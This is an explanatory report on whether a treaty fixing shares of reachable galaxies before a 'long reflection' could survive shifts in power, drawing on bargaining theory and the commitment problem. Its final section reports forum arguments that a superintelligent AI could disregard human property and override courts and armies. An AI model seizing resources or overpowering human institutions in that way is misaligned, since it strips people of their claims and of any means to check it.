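# Dividing cosmic resources before a long reflection: would fixed shares survive shifts in power?

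## What would be divided, and why before the pause

The long reflection is a proposed period in which people would hold back from settling space, and from other steps they could not undo, while they worked out what the future ought to contain. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill are its best-known advocates. During this period, an enormous amount of wealth would have no owner. This wealth, called "cosmic resources" here, is the matter, energy and room of the Solar System, of other stars, and of the galaxies that travellers from Earth could still reach. One suggestion is that states should agree on a "division" before the period begins, fixing each party's final share of these resources.

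### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) says humanity must reach existential security before it begins the long reflection. He uses the term for a state in which the risk of extinction, or of some equally permanent ruin, is low and stays low. The third phase, "achieving our potential", follows the reflection, according to *What is existential security*, a forum post consisting mostly of excerpts from the book. Ord describes the reflection fairly loosely. In the passage at the head of the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, he writes that people would be able to "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire" and to compare the futures open to them.

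MacAskill argues that people today probably hold moral views that will appal their descendants, just as Aristotle defended slavery despite thinking harder about ethics than almost anyone of his time. Settlers would carry those views across the galaxy. In an interview excerpted by MichaelA (2020) in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years, with far better technology and knowledge than today's, before anyone moved to the stars. He compared this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career, since 10,000 years is a small fraction of the billions that civilisation may last.

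He gave a longer figure, "perhaps" a million years, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. He said AI systems might supply arguments in moral philosophy during that time, but people should keep judging what is right and wrong, at least at first. He thought it reckless to tell an obedient AI to find out what is right and then do it, because that would close off options. When asked whether events would really go this way, he said it was very unlikely.

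Nobody has settled how long the period should be. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) quotes published figures from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. This report uses "the pause" for any such period, whatever its length. The pause would apply only to settling space and other irreversible choices. Economies could keep growing and laboratories could keep working, and MacAskill wants people to come out of the pause cleverer and better informed.

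### How much there is, and what waiting costs

The expansion of space is speeding up, so a traveller who left today, even at the speed of light, could never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the part still within reach the affectable universe. It is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, and it holds about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. That is less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe.

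Measured against the galaxies in it, the sphere's radius shrinks by about one light-year each year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius *r*, so the fraction lost each year is about 3/*r*, or 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. This is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. A pause of 10,000 years would mean losing some 30,000 galaxies, or two millionths of the total, and a pause of a million years would mean losing 0.02%. The loss reaches 1% only after about 50 million years. It becomes large on the scale of a billion years, when about a fifth of the galaxies would be gone. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain.

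Ord thinks the relative figure should guide a decision. A year of waiting would make up for the loss if it raised the chance of a successful departure by one part in 5 billion, or improved what people went on to do in each galaxy by that much. Waiting also wastes starlight, since stars burn whether or not anyone collects their light. Ord thinks this loss may also be small, because stars radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as starlight. A civilisation able to release a fair part of the rest, for instance by dropping matter into black holes, would lose little of the energy available to it.

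These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy driving the acceleration has a constant density. If its density grew instead, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilisation that waited might run out of time. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on the number of galaxies within reach. Ord reports that measurements fit the standard model to within about 10% but do not yet exclude the alternatives. Speed also affects the total, since ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but the proportion lost by waiting would be nearly the same.

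Ord's estimates of power show how unevenly these resources are distributed. Humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, less than a ten-thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that strikes the Earth. The Sun's total output is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and the combined output of all the stars in the affectable universe is about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The Solar System is therefore enormously valuable by the standards of any present state, though it supplies only about one part in 10²⁰ of the total power.

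### Unequal growth, and what each side would fear

States that were equal when the pause began would probably not be equal when it ended. They differ in population, in how much they invest and in which inventions they make first, and small differences compound. If two economies started at the same size and one grew a tenth of a percentage point faster each year, it would be about 2.7 times as large as the other after a thousand years and, if the gap lasted, more than 20,000 times as large after 10,000. Advanced AI could open such a gap far sooner. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a country with a temporary technical lead could make it permanent by seizing resources in the Solar System, where the gain in energy is about a billionfold, and could come to dominate the others without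 fighting them. A pause would forbid that seizure while it lasted. Parties that had fallen behind by its end would have to fear that the strongest would take everything, and even a party ahead at the start could not be sure of staying ahead.

### Two great powers and an equal split

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a simple case, used here as the running example. Two great powers, the United States and China, each control 10 units of resources today. Without an agreement, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. The winner would then control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each power thinks both are equally likely to win. They can instead agree now on equal shares of 5,000 units each. In the paper, the agreement comes before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly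 speeds up its own improvement, and there is no long reflection. The case has the same structure if the powers make the agreement before the pause and would otherwise compete at its end.

The agreement is meant to decouple each party's final share from its chance of winning a war when the pause ends. If *p* is the first power's chance of winning such a war and *s*(*p*) is the share it finally receives, shares are decoupled when *s*(*p*) is the same for every *p* from 0 to 1. Without a division, the first power can expect about 5,000 units on average at *p* = 0.5, about 9,000 at *p* = 0.9, and about 1,000 at *p* = 0.1. Under a decoupled equal split, it receives 5,000 in all three cases.

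The definition allows unequal shares, since a split of 70 to 30 is just as decoupled if it stays at 70 to 30. Anyone can grow at any rate during the pause, and an owner can later choose to sell part of its share. The definition also doesn't specify what the shares are for. Forethought suggests that early deals could cover only ownership and exclude plans for use. This would settle who decides about a galaxy and leave the question of what should happen there for the pause.

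An agreement that aims at decoupling can fail to achieve it. The obvious danger is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself not to. In the example, the power with *p* = 0.99 when the pause ends has promised away 5,000 units that it could probably take.

The agreement has to come before the pause, while neither power knows which of them will be in that position. Forethought's case for an early deal depends on this uncertainty, much as homeowners can insure against lightning only before it strikes.

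### What a share could consist of

An agreement on "half each" must specify what is being divided. The most literal option is to divide space into named regions. The two powers could pass an imaginary plane through the Sun and take one side each. On the largest scales this would be roughly fair, because matter is spread fairly evenly over distances beyond about 300 million light-years, by the figure Ord cites. Within the Milky Way it might not be, since the Sun sits well away from the centre and most such planes would cut the galaxy unequally. If one power instead took the near half of the sphere and the other the far half, the second would bear all the losses from the pause, because expansion puts galaxies out of reach from the outer edge inward.

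Dividing resources by fractions avoids the need for a map of them. Each power would own a fixed proportion of whatever people later auctioned or produced, such as half the energy that collectors gather from the Sun, or half the proceeds from selling rights to stars. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill raised the idea of a version for individuals, in which each person would get one ten-billionth of the universe and could trade it afterwards. He guessed that each share might come to a thousand galaxies, but by Ord's count of the galaxies still within reach, it would be about two. Forethought imagines a "star credit", a tradable certificate that gives every citizen of a country the same fractional claim on the stars that country administers.

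Forethought points out that if stars are auctioned to the highest bidder, twice the money buys twice the stars. A power that had outgrown its rival during the pause would then buy the larger share, so final holdings would still depend on growth. To prevent that, the two powers would have to agree in advance what fraction of the proceeds each would get, or give each side the same number of bidding credits and bar them from adding other wealth.

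Forethought also considers the possibility that nobody owns space resources, and that a public agency or some collective procedure, perhaps run with the help of AI, decides how to use them. A division would then allot votes. Two powers with equal votes would each hold a veto, so neither could use any resources without the other's consent. If each instead owned a region or a fraction of the resources, it could use its share independently.

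### Title and possession

Title is an agreed right to a share, whether or not the owner physically controls it. Possession is physical control of a resource, with the means to defend it. One party can have title while another has possession, as when squatters occupy a house whose owner is abroad. No state currently has title to any part of space, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars national claims to celestial bodies.

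A division made before the pause could grant only title, because the parties would have promised not to settle space until the pause ended. Even then, taking possession of most of the resources would take a very long time. The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, is about 50 million light-years away, so an owner who set out on the day the pause ended would need at least 50 million years to take possession of anything there. Ord estimates that travellers at the speed of light would need 30 billion years to arrive at half of the galaxies within reach. A power with good rockets could take possession of the Moon, the asteroids and the Sun's light within years or decades, whether or not it had title to them. On the day the pause ended, each of the two powers in the example would have title to about 10 billion galaxies but possess little beyond its own territory on Earth.

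## The case for settling shares while nobody knows who will be stronger

Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, makes the fullest argument for an early division in the group's March 2026 essay on a deal between the United States and China. Moorhouse treats the division as mutual insurance, in which each power gives up some of what it would get if it won, to avoid the risk of losing almost everything.

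### What the contest is worth to each side

In the running example, an equal split of 5,000 units each gives a power no more on average than an even chance of winning 10,000. The powers have a reason to sign because they are risk-averse. Moorhouse assumes that both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so extra resources matter less to a power that already has a lot. The value of *r* units is therefore log₁₀(*r*). Every tenfold increase adds 1, so going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

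Winning, which yields 10,000 units (10⁴), is then worth 4, and losing, which leaves 1 unit (10⁰), is worth 0. A power whose chance of winning is *p* has an expected value of 4*p*. Moorhouse then finds the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the power values as much as the gamble, which is 10⁴ᵖ units. At even odds it is 10², or 100 units. An equal split guarantees 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

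Each power would settle for anything above 100 units, so just over 200 would be enough to satisfy both. The other 9,800 are the surplus from the deal, which they can share out however they like or spend partly on things they both value. In general, the surplus is

S(*p*) = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

and it shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's certainty equivalent | Rival's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
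|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.8 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

If each power had an even chance of winning the contest, both would prefer any split between 1:99 and 99:1 to the contest. Both prefer an equal split to the contest as long as the leader's chance of winning is below about 92%. At 99%, a deal is still possible, but the leader will insist on at least 91% of the resources.

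The surplus depends heavily on the assumption that the powers value resources by their logarithm. If they valued resources by their square root, which would make them less risk-averse, each certainty equivalent at even odds would be about 2,550 units and the surplus would fall to about 4,900. If they valued every unit equally, there would be no surplus. A government might do so if, for example, it believed that twice as many galaxies could hold twice as many good lives. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, warns that people have diminishing returns to resources now, but those returns may diminish less in future if resources can buy extra years of life instead of entertainments that nobody has time for.

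The surplus also depends on the stakes. If a defeated power could keep 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, each side would value the contest at 3,000 units, and the surplus would be 4,000. The figure of 98% of all resources therefore should not be treated as an estimate. The more general result is more robust. When two risk-averse parties face risks that are not perfectly correlated, some way of sharing those risks will leave both better off.

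### Why waiting makes the deal worse

Moorhouse argues that, whatever the odds are today, the powers should expect to lose by waiting to sign until they know more about each other and about space.

The argument begins with the fact that today's odds are the best forecast of tomorrow's. If both powers expected the leader's chance to rise from 0.8 to 0.9 next year, they would already put it at 0.9. The odds will move, but the powers cannot expect them to rise or fall on average. Such a quantity is called a martingale.

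The argument also depends on the shape of the surplus. Plotted against *p*, the surplus is a concave curve, meaning it bends downwards everywhere, and it peaks at even odds. Suppose the leader's chance is 0.8 and that news over the coming year will move it to 0.9 or 0.7, each equally likely. If it moves to 0.7, the surplus rises by 944 units, from 8,409 to 9,353. If it moves to 0.9, the surplus drops by 2,392 units, to 6,016. The average is 7,685, or 724 less than today. The expected surplus falls from any starting point, because on a concave curve a step towards the peak gains less than an equal step away from it loses.

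Moorhouse shows that if the powers have a fixed way of sharing the surplus, the weaker one should hurry to settle, even though its luck might turn, and the stronger one has a reason to hold out. If they always split the surplus evenly, a deal today gives the leader 5,789 units (its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus) and the rival 4,211. A year later the leader would get either 6,989 or 5,308, which is 6,148 on average, and the rival's average would fall to 3,852. The leader gains on average by waiting because good news raises what it could demand by much more than bad news lowers it. The rival has so little to fall back on in either case that good news barely helps it.

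The weaker power can overcome this by offering better terms now. It could propose that the leader take 6,148 units today and leave it 3,852, the averages each could expect from waiting. Both powers dislike risk, so each would rather have its average for certain. If value is measured by the logarithm of a power's units, waiting is worth the same as a guaranteed 6,091 units to the leader and 3,759 to the rival, so both do better by signing. Moorhouse reaches this conclusion through the Coase theorem, an economic result which says that parties who can bargain freely will not leave a joint gain unclaimed.

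The example also suggests that the shrinking surplus overstates the loss from a short delay. The two powers could still divide all 10,000 units next year. By waiting, they lose certainty about the terms, which in this case is worth about 150 units to the two of them together, whereas the expected surplus falls by 724. The loss becomes very large only if they wait until the contest is nearly decided, because by then the leader has no reason to sign and each side has in effect taken the original gamble.

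Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017), in *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information*, trace this effect to a 1971 paper by Jack Hirshleifer, who showed that better information about the future can leave everyone worse off in expectation, because people cannot share a risk once they know how it will turn out. *The Two Faces of Information*, an economics working paper, describes how public news weakens mutual insurance but also helps each person prepare on their own. For example, a state that learned early that it was falling behind could spend more on defence or look for allies. Moorhouse's model leaves out this benefit because its powers can only sign or wait.

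### Real ignorance and the veil of ignorance

Insurance is a selfish reason to sign early. Moorhouse also suggests, more tentatively, that early deals would tend to be fairer, drawing on two thought experiments about ignorance.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1953 that a person judges a society impartially by choosing as if they had the same chance of landing in every position in it. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin 2001) sets out how Harsanyi derived from this idea a form of utilitarianism, the view that the best society is the one with the highest average utility. John Rawls used a thicker "veil of ignorance", behind which people know general facts about economics and psychology but don't know their own class, wealth, talents or values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls was reacting against John Locke's social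 contract, in which people bargain with full knowledge of who they are, so the rich and powerful can use their "threat advantage" to get better terms. Under Locke's contract, a small class of propertied men ends up holding the vote.

In the two-power example, Harsanyi and Rawls would both recommend 5,000 units for each power. They often disagree in other cases, because Rawls gives priority to the people who are worst off and Harsanyi to average utility. But when the total is fixed and value is measured by the logarithm of resources, equal shares give both the highest average utility and the best result for whoever gets least.

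Two powers that don't know which of them will win are behind a veil of a sort, and a real one. In the forum post that announced the essay, Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), the claim is that deals made in shared ignorance tend to reflect "mutual benefit rather than bargaining power". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

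At even odds, the claim is exactly right. If each power privately wrote down how many of the 10,000 units the eventual winner should keep, choosing the rule that is best for itself on average, both would write 5,000 and have nothing to bargain over. But with logarithmic utility, the best rule for a power with chance *p* of winning is that the winner keeps 10,000 × *p* units, so at odds of 80:20 the leader would write 8,000 and the rival 2,000. They would then have to bargain, each knowing what the other could do if the talks failed.

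Harsanyi's argument has the same weak point. It requires equal chances, and Mongin thinks the step from "I don't know who I will be" to "I am equally likely to be anyone" is easy to attack even in a thought experiment. Two actual governments would have a fair idea of who was ahead from intelligence reports and growth forecasts. Moorhouse accepts that their veil of ignorance would be only partial.

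A long pause could make it harder to predict who will end up stronger. Vermeule (2001), writing in the *Yale Law Journal* about veils of ignorance in constitutions, points out that a decision may mainly affect the descendants of the people who make it. If its effects last long enough, those people may be unable to predict what their descendants will be like, and so unable to favour them. Few people in the year 1000 could have named the strongest states of the year 2000. If power shifted as unpredictably during a pause of 10,000 years, each side's initial odds of ending up strongest would be much closer to even than the current balance of power suggests. But if advanced AI settled the contest within a few decades, whoever led in computer chips and laboratories at the start would be much more likely to win.

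Rawls's veil also differs from the real one in being imaginary, so anyone can step behind it at any time, including after they have won. A reader of the copy of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, uses this to argue that some agents would need no early deal. They would work out afterwards what everyone would have agreed to beforehand, and then honour it. This would be like an insurance company that compensated people whose houses had burned down and only then collected premiums from everyone else. A state that could trust its rival to do this would have little need for a treaty, but the reader admits there is no guarantee that all the parties will be like this when it first matters.

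### Whether two owners are better than one

Moorhouse also argues that sharing would benefit people outside the negotiations. If one power took everything, a single autocrat might impose narrow values on the whole future, and nobody would have anywhere else to go. With even two separate systems, people could compare them. The two could also practise moral trade, in which parties with different values each give way on what matters less to them in return for what matters more. If one power cared most about preventing suffering and the other about leaving some galaxies untouched, each could adopt the other's rule while giving up little that it values. Moorhouse adds that someone who is unsure which values are right should prefer a mixed future to one shaped by a single set.

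This argument depends much less on equal shares than the fairness argument does. One percent of the galaxies within reach is about 200 million galaxies, and a civilisation could try a different way of living in far fewer. A lopsided deal would therefore keep much of the variety that an equal one would.

The variety may not be worth having. In a reply to Forethought and finm, a reader called OscarD worries that two powers expanding into space side by side might fight, threaten each other, or burn through resources in a race to claim them. OscarD would rather see the United States and China build one superintelligent AI together and give each country some influence over its decisions. OscarD also thinks moral trades would be easier inside a single agent that was uncertain about morality than between two rivals.

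That proposal asks each government to entrust its future to a machine it shares with its main competitor. This seems no more practical than a treaty, though OscarD thinks it is not much less practical. But the worry about threats is serious, because a power with its own galaxies could do terrible things in them and could extort concessions by threatening to. The case for plurality is strongest if one expects a sole winner to be a dictator, and much weaker if one expects a broadly accountable government that leaves room for internal disagreement.

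### Forecast power and realised power

The division is meant to stop shares from depending on strength, and the 80:20 case shows how far it can do that. The leader's forecast power is its chance of winning on the day of signing. Its realised power is its chance at the end of the pause, which will have changed, perhaps by a lot. If the treaty holds, the leader's share does not depend on its realised power. But the share can still depend on its forecast power, because both sides knew the forecast when they bargained.

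With a forecast of 0.8, the leader will refuse anything under about 1,585 units, and its rival will accept anything over about 6. Where they settle within that range depends on how they bargain. Splitting the surplus evenly gives the leader 5,789 units, as before. Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution instead, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. It gives the leader about 7,850 units and the rival about 2,150. With a forecast of 0.9, the leader gets about 8,850. Under that rule, each side's share of the galaxies would be close to its chance of winning the war that the treaty was meant to replace.

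The rival still has good reason to sign. Without a treaty, it has an 80% chance of being left with 1 unit, while a treaty guarantees it 2,150. The leader gains as well, but power still affects how the resources are divided.

It also means that some of the fear of falling behind moves to the years before the signing. Under either rule, a leader that could raise its forecast from 0.8 to 0.9 would gain at least 1,000 units, a tenth of the total. A government that knew talks were coming would therefore have a strong reason to speed up its weapons programme, or to exaggerate it. Moorhouse sets aside the problem of exaggeration by assuming that the two powers agree on the odds.

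In Denderski and Stoltenberg's model, countries insure each other against bad years, and each has some private knowledge of its own prospects. A country with bad private news has a reason to claim that its prospects are good, because it can demand better terms if it seems able to manage alone. Better public information can improve the insurance, as long as the private information is precise enough. When they fitted the model to data from 70 countries, governments being open about their own prospects improved risk sharing ten times as much as better forecasts from the International Monetary Fund did. The result may not carry over from national income to secret weapons programmes, but it counts against the advice to sign as early as possible. Two powers that suspected each other of bluffing might do better to spend some years on inspections first, even if the odds of each becoming the stronger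 shifted a little in the meantime.

The powers could also agree to ignore the forecast and divide the resources equally, which is the obvious choice, or in proportion to population. At odds of 80:20, an equal split is still a good bargain for the leader, which gets 5,000 units in place of a gamble it values at 1,585. It gives up only what it might have gained by bargaining harder. A leader might accept that for the sake of a quick agreement, or because its own people thought equal shares were fair. Above a forecast of about 92%, it would do better to refuse. An equal split is therefore possible across most of the range of odds, but the model predicts it only when the odds are even.

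Countries with no realistic chance of winning would do worst. By the same arithmetic, a state with one chance in a thousand has a certainty equivalent of about 1.01 units, so it would sign for almost nothing. Most of the world's states are in roughly that position. Moorhouse argues that voluntary deals improve the prospects of everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. Compared with a future in which one power takes everything, that may be true even for countries that the two great powers leave out. But India and Brazil would take little comfort in losing nothing if the reason was that they would have got nothing anyway. To give them a real share, the parties would need a principle of fairness from outside the model.

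### The assumption that the deal will hold

All of these figures compare the contest with a share the powers are certain to receive, but Moorhouse doesn't claim that any share is certain. Of the deals the essay considers, those between great powers look the most promising and the least tractable. Moorhouse is "more hopeful than not" that AI systems for monitoring and enforcement could make such a deal hold.

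Other models give less encouraging results when a party can back out. In Denderski and Stoltenberg's model, any country can abandon the insurance scheme, and those doing well at the time are the most tempted to leave. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, considers a government that must divide resources with an opposing group whose military strength it doesn't know. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace when there is little uncertainty, but prefers to risk a war when there is a lot. This is probably because a division can guarantee peace only if it would satisfy the group at its strongest, and the government must give up more to do that as the range of possible strengths widens. Shared ignorance helps Moorhouse's powers agree because neither can fight once it has signed.

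Moorhouse points out that a deal can be worth making even if it isn't perfectly reliable. Suppose each power has even odds of winning the contest, and an equal split has a 50% chance of collapsing for some reason unrelated to strength, which would return them to that contest. Each would value the deal at about 707 guaranteed units, seven times what the contest is worth. But a treaty of this kind is most likely to fail when one side has become strong enough to do without it. If it always failed in that case, each power would be left with the original gamble, worth 100 units. The deal adds value only in cases where a power that could take 10,000 units settles for 5,000.

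## The objection that the stronger side can always reopen the division

When the long reflection ends, one power will probably be stronger than the other. The stronger power can keep its agreed share or go to war for more. What it would gain from a war depends on its chance of winning and on how much the war would destroy, and having signed the treaty before the reflection changes neither. The two powers signed because neither knew which of them would end up stronger. Once the stronger power knows, it no longer has that reason to accept the division.

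Forethought accepts that a power confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong selfish reason to break the deal. An insurer has a similar reason not to pay after lightning strikes a house, but a court would force it to. Two great powers have no court above them, and sanctions and a bad reputation would hardly deter a power if breaking the deal let it overpower everyone who might punish it.

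### Why two states can fail to keep a bargain that suits both

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments ever fight. Wars are expensive, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. If two countries agree that one of them has a 70% chance of winning a war over a province, they could split the province 70 to 30 and save the lives and the money. Fearon finds two main reasons why they might not. Governments keep secrets about their strength and have reasons to bluff, so one may demand more than the other will give. And even if they understand each other perfectly, they may still face a commitment problem.

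Fearon's main case is a declining country that faces a growing one. The growing country wants to avoid a war while it is still weak, so it would like to promise future moderation. But once it has grown, it can demand more, and the declining country will have to give way because fighting would by then be even worse. Both countries can foresee this, so the declining country attacks even if it doesn't fear an invasion, because it would rather fight now than live with the peace its rival could dictate later.

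In 1914, German leaders were watching Russia's army grow. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy there, and Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with it, so Fearon thinks the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doesn't claim that this problem caused the First World War by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

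This objection doesn't assume that either side is greedy or badly informed. Inspections may discourage bluffing, but they can't remove the stronger side's temptation to reopen the division, which both sides already understand. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain.

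Many agreements hold because each side fears retaliation, but Fearon describes a case where retaliation is impossible. Two gunslingers would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live in the same town, neither can count on punishing a betrayal, because the victim will be dead. A power with a decisive strategic advantage could likewise betray its rival and leave it unable to retaliate.

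### How large a shift it takes

Powell works out how far the balance of power has to move before the declining side attacks. To illustrate his condition, suppose two powers have agreed on equal shares of cosmic resources and value every unit equally. A war would destroy a fifth of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. Each power has a 50% chance of winning today, but both can see that the declining power's chance will fall to 20% by the end of the pause.

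At that point the rising power would have an 80% chance of winning the 80% of the prize that survives a war, so it would expect 64% from fighting. That is more than its agreed half, so it breaks the deal. It may not need to fight, because the declining power would expect only 16% from a war and would gain by accepting new terms. But those terms must give the rising power at least 64%, which leaves at most 36% for the declining power. If the declining power attacks today instead, it has an even chance of winning 80% of the prize, which is worth 40%. So it attacks before the shift, and each side can expect 40% when each could have had 50%.

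If a war would destroy two fifths of the prize, the rising power would expect to get only 48% of it by fighting at the end of the pause, which is less than the half it already has. The declining power would expect only 30% from attacking early. Neither has a reason to fight, so the division holds.

In general, the declining side attacks when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that a war destroys. In the illustration, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.2. With two fifths destroyed, 0.3 × 0.6 is 0.18, well below 0.4. To provoke an attack, the declining side's chance would have to fall by more than 25 percentage points if war destroyed a fifth of the prize, and by more than 67 if it destroyed two fifths. A power that starts at even odds has only 50 points to lose.

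A division can also fail without a war. If fighting would destroy 30% of the prize, the rising power would expect to get 56% of the prize by fighting, so it would insist on new terms. The declining power would wait and give way, because it could still hope to keep 44% by doing so, compared with 35% if it attacked at once.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Rising power expects from a later war | Most the declining power could then keep | Declining power expects from attacking now | Result |
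|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 36% | 40% | The declining power attacks first |
| 30% | 56% | 44% | 35% | The rising power gets new terms without a war |
| 40% | 48% | 52% | 30% | The equal division holds |

These results depend on both powers being able to see the shift coming. This is consistent with Moorhouse's argument that neither power can expect the odds to move in its favour, because Moorhouse's odds are about who will eventually win the contest, while the odds here are about who would win a war fought on a given day. For example, two countries can have equal armies this year while everyone knows that one has the faster-growing economy.

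If neither power could tell which of them would rise, neither would have a reason to attack. Each would be as likely to gain from the shift as to lose, so waiting would be worth 50% on average if they settled peacefully afterwards, while fighting at once would be worth 40%. The danger begins when the trend becomes visible, and a pause of centuries would give the powers a long time to notice it.

### What a pause makes harder

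In ordinary politics, a rising state has something to offer its rival immediately. In Powell's model, two states divide a new "pie" every year, and the rising state can give its rival all of this year's pie. It can also promise part of later pies, but its rival won't believe a promise that would leave the rising state with less than it could win by fighting. Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, calls this limit a "liquidity constraint". The smaller the current pie, the more likely the states are to fight, because the rising state has less to offer its declining rival.

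In the illustration where war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rising power can credibly offer 36%, slightly less than the 40% its rival wants. If about 6% of the total value were available at once, the rising power could close the gap by handing over all of it. But cosmic resources yield nothing during a pause, so the powers have only their income from the Earth. By Ord's figures, humanity now controls about one part in 30 trillion of the Sun's output, and an even smaller fraction of the output of all stars. If every unit of resources counts equally, any transfer from that income would be far too small to close the gap. A government that cared much more about its first trillion watts than its last might still accept such a transfer.

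Powell mentions that loans or foreign aid can ease the constraint. That may help a government in a civil war, but if the great powers have together claimed everything within reach, no one else will have resources to lend or give them.

A rising power could still give away some of its strength, and Fearon points out that it may want to, since limiting its own growth could save it from attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, in this way. During a pause, the equivalent might be sharing a new technology or capping the size of an army. This would keep the odds closer to even, leaving less of a shift to offset. It would work only for sources of strength that one state can reliably pass to another, which may be possible with computer chips but is much less so with a talented population.

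Powell describes a further problem, which grows with the length of the pause. Deterring an attack costs money every year, so a state that can deter its rival may still prefer war if winning would end that expense for good. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and wondered whether the country had a duty to start a war at the best available moment. A successful war would save far more over a pause of 10,000 years than over the decades Eisenhower had in mind.

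Finally, neither power would yet occupy its share. The illustration treats breach as a war or a threat of war, which fits countries that already occupy their territory. When a pause ended, the faster power could settle more than half of the asteroids and wait to see what its rival did. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising side moves first in this way. Even if war would destroy two fifths of the prize, the declining power would by then have only a 20% chance of winning the remaining 60%, so it would expect just 12% from fighting. It might therefore tolerate losing up to 88%. The equal division that looked safe when breach required a war is much less safe when the stronger side can begin by occupying empty space.

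### If force cost nothing

Textbook market models begin with people who own things and trade them. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein 2007) replaces ownership with a ranking by strength. Anyone can take anything from anyone weaker and loses nothing by doing so.

Suppose there are several houses and each person can live in only one. The strongest person takes the house they like best, the next strongest takes their favourite from the rest, and so on down to the weakest. The result would be the same even if the weakest person had started with the deed to the best house. It is also efficient in the economist's sense that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, a property for which economists often praise markets.

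The stronger side takes as much as it can use. In the 10,000-unit example, a stronger power that could use only 6,000 units would take 6,000 and leave 4,000, even if the treaty promised each side 5,000. Without such a limit, it would take everything. Piccione and Rubinstein set that case aside as uninteresting because people can physically consume only so much. But they accept that the desire for wealth as a source of influence or status may have no limit, and one would expect a state competing for galaxies to have those motives.

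The jungle is a thought experiment, which Rubinstein calls a rhetorical exercise about what economics students absorb from their courses. It shows that titles are worthless if the strong lose nothing by using force, everyone agrees on who is stronger, and the weak cannot form alliances, but it gives no reason to expect those conditions. The first condition matters because, by Powell's arithmetic, an equal division can survive an 80:20 imbalance of power if war is destructive enough. But Rubinstein also remarks that when everyone knows who is stronger, the weak can be persuaded to hand over their goods without resistance. The destructiveness of war protects a weaker power only if it can convince its rival that it would fight.

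### Whether property would outlast the transition

The AI researcher Simon Lermen makes a more sweeping version of the objection in the forum post *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), which disputes the belief that shares in AI companies will one day be exchangeable for moons and galaxies. Lermen argues that property always rests on somebody's power to defend it. The Spanish, for example, had better weapons than the Aztecs and took their gold. A superintelligent AI would be stronger than every court and army that now protects property, so it would have no reason to give humans the universe just because of entries in a government database. Several such AIs might respect one another's property, but they wouldn't need to respect that of humans.

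The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that property might survive, but that this was one possibility among many. If AI turns out hostile, nobody will own anything. But AI might follow its developers' instructions as they meant them, which would probably include obeying the law. The new order could then develop from the old one, because those in charge would be rich people with a stake in existing property, and nobody would have time to replace the system during the transition.

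Another reader answered that technological change often lets new elites displace old ones, as industrial capitalists displaced the aristocracy, and that a small committee controlling the AI would have little need of the shareholders. A different reader thought such a committee might divide the universe among its members and build later AI systems to guard the boundaries. That reader put the chance of this at more than 1% but did not expect it. Such a division would still be among the people who held power at the time, as the objection predicts, and earlier titles would matter only if the committee chose to follow them.

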